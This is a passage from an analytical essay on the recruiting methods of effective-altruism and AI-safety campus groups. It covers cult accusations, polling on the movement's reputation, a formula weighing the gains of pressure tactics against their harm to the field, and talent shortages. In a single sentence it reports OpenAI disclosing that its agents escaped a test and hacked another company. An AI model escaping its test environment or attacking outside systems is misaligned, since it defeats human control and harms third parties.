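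The article also shows that some recruiting looks fine when a newspaper reports on it. It quoted the Global Challenges Project's website, which told students, "You're right to be skeptical of these claims." When the reporter told Mukobi that some people considered the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern. His group had also stopped giving away Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after the racist message became public.

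EA's popularity on campus did not obviously suffer. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* found that its profile had kept rising after FTX collapsed, and quoted one student's description of it as "a huge trend on campus, seeping into everything". A higher profile does not necessarily mean a better reputation, though, because a trend can annoy as many people as it attracts.

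The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* makes the most direct attack on the methods. It accuses CEA of paying recent graduates to attend classes, pass themselves off as undergraduates and convert the students they meet, and calls the system "designed to indoctrinate". It quotes a job advertisement for campus organisers that sought people with an "intuitive grasp of how to build rapport with" students and discussed finding the framings that would attract the most people. The Salient is openly hostile, and an advertisement for sociable recruiters doesn't show that any of them lied about who they were. Still, CEA published the advertisement, which helped the Salient portray it as an organisation that wants efficiency rather than truth.

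Some intensive events now invite public attention. In July 2026, nearly 60 people moved into a converted Berkeley hotel for a month-long bootcamp on making videos, partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They lived there free but had to post a video by midnight each day or leave. A journalist attended and reported on it in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. It would be hard to hide much about a retreat where the guests are filming, and organisers who expect press coverage have a good reason to avoid anything that would embarrass them.

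Other campaigns may harm career recruiters who have nothing to do with them. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes a group, Irreplaceable, which offered organisers $2,000 a week to arrange student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. A sceptic called this astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Students who have heard about paid protest organisers on campus may not distinguish them from people recruiting for research careers.

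### What critics mean by a cult

Hostility to EA became much louder in autumn 2026. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that a White House memo attacked the movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, and that Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a White House memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", mocking its concern for farmed animals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that groups tied to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

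A friend and an enemy of the movement both begin their accounts of the backlash with events in AI rather than with anything that happened to a student at a retreat. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, blames the administration's anger on EA's concern about AI. He begins with OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and three days later Amodei called for slower development. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, by the hostile blogger DataRepublican, begins with Coxon's post, which had more than 170 million views. Right-wing commentators suspected a coordinated campaign, looked into who funded the groups calling for a slowdown, and repeatedly found links to EA.

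Student journalists can be just as uninterested in recruiting. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces donations, past jobs and friendships among people who support a slowdown, and accuses them of using the summer's events to gain political influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. These critics would presumably object to the policies even if no supporter had been recruited.

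The word "cult" makes the criticisms harder to separate because it can refer to a group with strange beliefs, one that predicts the end of the world, or one that draws people in and makes it hard for them to leave. Only the last meaning is about recruiting. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult". Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls it a "secular cult" and mentions that many followers first encounter EA as undergraduates in science and engineering. But it mostly attacks EA's moral views, such as the idea that the welfare of future people can outweigh the needs of those alive today.

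*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted in the Hindustan Times, calls such charges "too crude" and says critics of AI doomerism find it easier to attack the people than the argument. I think that is mostly right about the politicians but less fair to the students in Cambridge, who had just met the recruiters. An organiser can't answer the charge of strange beliefs by being gentler, but if she keeps students up late, discourages outside reading and makes their friendships depend on agreement, she makes the worst version of the charge partly true.

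Recruiting can therefore damage the field's reputation even when it isn't the reason critics are hostile. The Salient links its complaints about campus organisers to the jobs that former members now hold in government AI bodies. A critic who already wants to discredit those bodies can use a real story about manipulation to persuade readers who don't share his politics, and might be less convincing without it.

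### What the polls can show

Most Americans have no opinion of effective altruism (EA) that recruiters could damage. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation sympathetic to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After reading respondents' explanations of effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% knew what it was.

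Of the people who did know about EA, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. The year before, *Pulse 2024* had found 51% positive and 38% negative on its strictest test of awareness. Despite the apparent improvement, Rethink Priorities did not find a reliable change, and few respondents knew about EA (one percent of 5,600 people is only 56). People who had also heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. That fits the idea that the scandal hurt EA, although people who follow financial news may differ in other ways too.

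The survey also gave a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it. Fifty-seven percent liked the sound of it, down from 64% in 2024, and only 7% disliked it. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, by 67% to 50%. Recruiting can't easily explain this gap, since these people hadn't heard of EA before the survey. Some of the political division over EA evidently comes from the ideas themselves, and it existed before the White House took an interest.

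None of these figures is about AI safety itself. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who promote AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships. That could reflect distrust of the people giving the warning, but it could equally mean that losing a job feels more real to people than extinction does.

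A national poll is a poor tool for studying recruiting because so few people have met a recruiter. Awareness of EA is higher among people who went to elite universities, so a campus survey would work better. If one student in ten knew of the local group, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 who could say what they thought of it, where they had heard about it and whether they had been to an event. Researchers could then compare universities before and after some of the groups gave up scripts or high-pressure retreats. If the groups that changed became better liked than those that didn't, the change in methods would probably be part of the reason.

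### Growth alongside criticism

The field grew rapidly even as critics called it a cult, and it has also gained money and official attention. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy efforts that followed governments' interest in AI safety include export controls, international meetings and new government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told a reporter in November 2026 that EA was "on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York the month before. He sees the attacks as an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now".

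AI safety programmes turn away far more people than they accept, which is good evidence against the claim that aggressive recruiting has ruined the field's reputation. If most able students thought of AI safety as a cult, these programmes would have trouble filling their places.

But the field may have grown less than it would have if its recruiters had put fewer people off. A field of 1,000 people might otherwise have had 1,300, and nobody could see the missing 300. AI was improving rapidly in the same years, which would have made more people worry about it however the recruiters behaved, and 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to the rise of advanced language models. The total also doesn't show how many of the missing people resembled Hawking's Alice. Much of the growth came before the attacks of autumn 2026, whose effect on next year's applicants is still unknown.

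Hostile coverage doesn't prove that recruiting did harm, either. As a field grows larger and richer, it recruits more students and threatens more commercial and political interests, so recruiting and hostility would rise together even if neither affected the other. The Economist presents the administration's attacks as a sign of EA's influence. A small reading group might use appalling methods without ever attracting a reporter, and a government adviser can be vilified nationally despite behaving well.

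On present evidence, recruiting methods have clearly put off some students and probably do modest harm to the field's reputation on particular campuses. They have also given hostile writers some useful material. I don't see good evidence that they caused much of the political hostility, which FTX and the fight over AI regulation explain much better.

### When officials take advice

Even modest harm may matter more now than in 2022, because a student whom a campus group recruited then may now be writing a briefing for a minister. The Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, and that this created a pipeline of people into AI companies, think tanks and the federal government.

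Suppose the minister learns that the group left the best objections out of its course. She can no longer tell whether her adviser has considered and rejected those objections or has never heard them. She also has reason to discount his advice, since a warning is less informative when it comes from people who would have given it whatever the evidence. The adviser may have read every critic since then, but he would have to prove it, perhaps at a hearing where an opponent could cite the syllabus.

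Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety as something "to lean into" or, like the Trump administration, push back against. She blames the money going to both sides, not recruiting. But officials who have picked a side need little reason to dismiss a warning from the other, and those who haven't may be looking for signs of whom to trust.

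The adviser's reputation matters more when his claims are harder to check. If he says that a model broke out of a test environment, the government can ask someone else to rerun the test. Nobody can check a claim that there is a 10% chance of human extinction in that way, so the minister has to rely much more on her opinion of him and of the people who trained him.

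## Whether pressure still pays once its costs are counted

Pressure gains recruits, whom organisers can count, but it also causes losses they can't count, such as a colleague resigning, a project failing because nobody questioned it or an official no longer listening. The earlier calculation that pressuring one student saves 160 lives in expectation left out these losses. Including them changes what the size of the danger can justify.

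### A fuller calculation

The net value of a pressure tactic is roughly:

S(nq − NqL) − h

S is the value of avoiding a catastrophe, for example the lives of the 8 billion people now alive. The number of extra recruits, minus anyone the tactic drove away, is n. Each worker lowers the chance of a catastrophe by q, so n workers lower it by nq.

N is the number of people already in the field, and L is the fraction of their output that the tactic destroys through worse reasoning, departures or distrust. The chance of a catastrophe therefore rises by NqL. The harm to the people under pressure, including those who never join, is h. It has to be in the same units as S, so if S is in lives, a miserable year counts as some fraction of a life.

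The formula treats all workers as equal, which they aren't. If a newcomer does half as much good as the average person already in the field, ten newcomers count as five. But the main result is easiest to see with equal workers.

### Larger stakes enlarge the losses too

S and q multiply both the gains and the losses, so the formula simplifies to Sq(n − NL) − h. A tactic makes a catastrophe less likely only if n is greater than NL, which does not depend on S.

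Suppose q is one in a million, so that each worker saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A tactic brings 12 extra recruits into a field of 1,000 but reduces the field's output by 1%, which is the work of ten people. The field gains the equivalent of two workers, or 16,000 lives. If the tactic reduces output by 1.5% instead, the field loses the work of 15 people to gain 12, a net loss of 24,000 lives. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives instead of 8 billion, the expected loss from this second case rises to 30 billion lives. An organiser who believes the stakes are higher therefore has more reason to avoid a tactic that leaves the field worse off.

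The stakes affect how much h matters. If pressure raises each student's chance of joining by 2 percentage points, the organisers must pressure 600 students to gain 12 recruits. Suppose this harms each student as much as losing a hundredth of a life. Then h is six lives, which is trivial compared with the benefit of 16,000 lives in the first case. For a cause ten thousand times less important, the benefit would be only 1.6 lives, less than the harm, so the organisers should not pressure the students. Someone who believes in side-constraints would object at this step that a wrong to 600 students doesn't become acceptable just because the benefit is much larger.

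A defender of pressure could reply that high stakes change n and L, perhaps because frightened recruits work harder or the public forgives more in an emergency. Either might be true, but both are claims about how people behave, and they need evidence beyond the fact that extinction would be terrible.

Some losses don't grow with S. If harsh recruiting by AI safety groups led people to stop giving to malaria charities that also carry the EA label, the loss would be the same however dangerous AI was. Such losses belong with h, and large enough stakes would make them look small too.

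### Ten recruits against a 1% loss

In a field of 1,000 people, a 1% loss of output cancels the gain from ten extra recruits. One per cent of a 2,000-hour working year is 20 hours, so the gain disappears if the tactic takes about half a week a year from each worker. Some might spend that time correcting a recruit's careless research, and others arguing online about a retreat. If an organiser's pressure gains one recruit, a loss of two hours a year per colleague is enough to cancel the gain. Nobody would notice a loss that small, let alone trace it to her.

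The loss matters even if it doesn't happen every time. If a tactic has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that reduces the field's output by a tenth, the expected loss is 1% of that output. Most organisers who tried the tactic would see only the new recruits and conclude that it was safe.

The real field probably has somewhat more than 1,000 people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 100 organisations together employ about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. On those figures, ten recruits would have made up for a 2.5% loss in 2022 but only a 0.9% loss in 2025. A reader who does technical safety research at a university thought the estimate missed many people whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. If the true number is 2,000, a 0.5% loss would cancel ten recruits.

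A tactic that did net good in a small field may therefore do net harm in a larger one, but only if its damage reaches more people as the field grows. A recruit who wastes the time of the five people around her does the same damage in a field of 400 as in a field of 4,000. Lost public trust spreads further, because it can affect everyone who needs outsiders to take a warning seriously.

Nobody has measured L. The evidence on reasoning, exhaustion and reputation suggests that pressure does damage but gives little indication of how much. Measuring L directly would be hopeless, because estimates of the field's size differ by several hundred workers and 1% of its output is the work of about ten. An organiser can't use the break-even figure to work out whether her tactic does more good than harm, but she can use it to see how little damage would cancel the benefit.

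### What another recruit adds in 2026

Ten recruits add ten people's work only if nobody else would have done that work. In 2026 that is doubtful for many new researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of these fellowships, puts its own rate at around 3% and the range for similar programmes at 1–5%.

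The review forecasts 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows this year, but there seem to be far fewer jobs for them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* finds that the number of people in technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year. Growth at that rate from the 620 people it counted in 2025 would add only about 130 jobs in a year. The comparison is rough, because the count misses some employers, some fellows go through several programmes, and hiring may have sped up since. But even five times as many new jobs would leave most of this year's fellows without one.

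When places are scarce, a new recruit may take one from someone else. Suppose pressure persuades a strong student to apply for a fellowship and she gets the last place. If the person she displaced would have done 90% as much good, the field has gained a tenth of a worker. Ten such recruits add the equivalent of one worker, and a loss of 0.1% across 1,000 people cancels that gain.

Rejection also increases h. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, whose author has received a number of rejections, warns that a rejection can discourage people so much that they leave the field. It would presumably hurt more if an organiser had recently told the applicant that nothing else was worth doing with her life.

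Low acceptance rates can exaggerate the surplus, though. Someone who applies to ten programmes, with an independent 3% chance at each, has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. The review also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so an excellent applicant might fill a place that would otherwise stay empty. Since even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, some rejected applicants are probably better than some who got in.

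The field is shorter of supervisors than of newcomers. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described a lack of senior researchers, each of whom can mentor only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision. When supervisors are scarce, an extra junior can reduce other people's output. If ten new recruits each take up 5% of a senior researcher's time, together they take up the equivalent of half a senior researcher's time until they can work alone.

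The field is also short of generalists, the people who manage programmes, run operations and organise other people's work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a policy institute whose fellowship drew thousands of applications in one round, while its opening for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, senior operations staff are especially hard to find, and one good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers.

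Grantmakers, who decide which projects a funder supports, may be the scarcest of all. The review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and hiring one fewer usually means the money goes unspent. Coefficient Giving has an obvious reason to make the job sound important, but if the figure is roughly right, one suitable recruit could matter more than dozens of extra applicants for research fellowships.

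The value of n therefore depends heavily on whom the recruiter finds. In this table, the workforce is 1,000 and the numbers are invented.

| Ten recruits who each... | Workers' worth gained | Loss of output that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| displace someone 90% as good | 1 | 0.1% |
| fill a post that would have stayed empty | 10 | 1% |
| fill an empty post and make four more hires possible | 50 | 5% |

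Most of the tactics in dispute are aimed at students, but the shortage is mainly of experienced people. Someone could cite the last row to defend using pressure on rare people only, but that argument wouldn't cover most of these tactics. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes organisations choosing between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission. A stressful weekend might make a student more committed, but it can't give her the management experience employers say is missing.

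Some of the scarce jobs don't require long experience. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, took that job straight after graduate school, and an AI governance grantmaker told the review's author that it is usually better to hire someone young and let them learn. A student group could therefore produce a valuable grantmaker within a few years. But grantmaking consists largely of spotting flaws in other people's plans, so it would suit a student who argued with the organisers better than one who gave in to them.

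The review's author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, both of which want more people to enter certain roles. The author also found almost no recent public information about hiring in AI policy. The evidence that experienced people and generalists are scarce is fairly consistent but comes mostly from employers' impressions.

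### Newcomers and automated research

Recruiting someone is also less useful if AI systems can do her job before she has learned it. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of next year's newcomers would never catch up with AI systems, and concluded that recruiters should already give less priority to people who are just starting out.

Another commenter replied that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research, and that most comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it. The first commenter answered that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, but agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

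Bergal replied that most field-building looks very good even on very short timelines, because people often become useful within a year. As a grantmaker, she has watched many careers develop. But we can't tell from "often" what fraction of recruits become useful that quickly, and a funder is more likely to hear about those who do.

Interviews by MATS Research partly support the pessimist. The interviewees expected demand for junior staff who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years. Experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. The interviewees also expected research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, to become more valuable. When a reader asked, MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 report had held up. If these forecasts are right,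 the field will increasingly need people with independent judgement, whom pressure may put off.

Training time also changes the break-even point. Suppose three years remain in which human work can make a difference. Ten recruits who each need a year of training would provide 20 useful person-years. Over the same three years, a 1% loss of work among 1,000 trained people removes 30 person-years, so a 0.67% loss is enough to cancel the recruits' contribution. If the recruits need two years of training, a 0.33% loss is enough.

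Short timelines favoured pressure when the only drawback was that recruits left early, because most of the departures came after the deadline. Here they count against it, because the existing workers are useful before the recruits are. This holds only if the damage starts at once. If distrust also takes a year to build up, the break-even in the first case returns to 1%. An organiser with short timelines would need to know whether her tactics will do harm before her recruits have learned their jobs.

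### Recruits who make AI more capable

For some recruits q is negative. A person who comes to believe that AI is the most important technology in history may take a job building it, and so bring the danger closer. If most of the people a tactic recruited did this, the tactic would make a catastrophe more likely, even if it did no harm to the existing workforce.

This is not typical of former MATS participants. For every one who works in capabilities (making AI more powerful), eight work in safety. If the capabilities worker does k times as much harm as a safety worker does good, the nine together do as much net good as 8 − k safety workers, so the programme reduces the danger as long as k is less than eight.

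One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that k is probably well below one, because far more people work on capabilities than on safety. If 10,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, for example, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would lower the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The actual ratio may be rising. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 30–40% a year, faster than the number working on technical safety.

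The argument assumes that the ratio of safety researchers to people building AI matters most. If the danger depends mostly on how soon very capable systems arrive, 500 more people building them could do harm that 500 more safety researchers wouldn't undo. Another commenter doubted that the two groups are separate. Research that makes today's systems behave well can help companies build stronger ones, so some jobs that count as safety may speed up AI development.

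Averages also obscure the effect of the few recruits who found companies. One recruit who starts a leading AI company could do more to speed up AI than hundreds of ordinary employees. If one recruit in 1,000 did enough harm to offset the good done by 1,000 safety workers, the group as a whole would do no net good. The claim that field-building led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore very damaging to the case for recruiting if it is true, and figures about typical careers can't be used to rebut it.

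Bergal has heard versions of this claim and isn't persuaded. She doubts that AI would have arrived enough later without field-building to give society much more useful time. She also expects any future effect of field-building on the speed of AI to be much smaller than its past effect, because so many other people and so much money now go into AI.

Overall, she judges that the harms of field-building, in which she includes Bankman-Fried's actions, have probably been "substantially outweighed by the positives". This is a personal best guess from someone whose job is to fund this work, and she says she is leaving out the details. Her strongest point is about future acceleration, because a few more recruits can hardly change the speed of an industry that already attracts enormous investment. Her point about the past is harder to assess, because nobody can observe a world in which the movement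 never existed.

80,000 Hours also thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones, though a rare bad outcome can still be very large. It accepts that people who think most current AI safety work is harmful have a valid reason to avoid field-building, but says they could instead support the parts they consider beneficial.

One commenter found it plausible that field-building has done net harm so far. The commenter thought such work tends to be bad if it mainly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, and good if it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. The commenter also thought that some field-building actively undermines what other field-building has achieved, which is the loss NqL represents. Neither Bergal nor her critics estimate the loss from pressure in particular.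 Even if field-building as a whole has done far more good than harm, its most manipulative tenth may have reduced the net benefit.

### Pressure against equally energetic honesty

The n in the formula should be the number of recruits that pressure adds to what equally energetic honest recruiting would achieve. An organiser who reports that her high-pressure retreat produced ten recruits is comparing it with holding no retreat, but she could have spent the same money and weekend on an honest one.

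Suppose the honest retreat has the same guests, speakers and follow-up calls, but leaves an afternoon free for checking claims and asks nobody to commit before going home. If it produces eight recruits, pressure adds two, and a loss of 0.2% across 1,000 workers, or four hours a year each, cancels that gain. If the honest retreat produces ten or more recruits, pressure adds nothing, and no value of S can make it worthwhile.

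L should also be a difference between the two methods, because honest recruiting has downsides too. Its recruits also need mentors, and some recruits will do poor work or go on to build more powerful AI. If honest recruiting takes more hours per recruit, a fair comparison should count the other useful work an organiser could do with the hours she saves by using pressure. Pressure could still come out ahead, but only if it had a real advantage in recruits and did very little damage to the field.

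A defender might object that the honest alternative is often a dull reading group that nobody attends. That is a good argument for more energy, and two of Bergal's testimonials suggest where it could go. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says that members of Harvard's AI safety group "made sure to bump me to apply to things" and seemed to believe in him. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research organisation Apollo, had worried about whether AI safety work was financially responsible. He felt there was "no excuse anymore" once personal grants removed that worry.

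Some of the best recruiting opportunities involve people who already want to do the work. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that many programmes send the same letter to everyone they turn down, including those who narrowly missed a place. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter and invites overqualified applicants to apply to teach. The Horizon accelerator invites its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. Nobody reports how many people these efforts keep in the field, and they can't create more mentors. But an organiser who keeps a strong rejected applicant from giving up gains a recruit without pressuring anyone.

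Experienced people usually have more to lose by changing careers, and honest recruiters can reduce that risk. One commenter on Bergal's essay proposed a kind of insurance for capable people who leave their jobs to try field-building. If they failed and couldn't find another decent job, a funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, and the commenter expected most people to find work within a few months. An engineer with children might find such an offer more persuasive than a weekend of talk about extinction, and she could show her family the terms before deciding.
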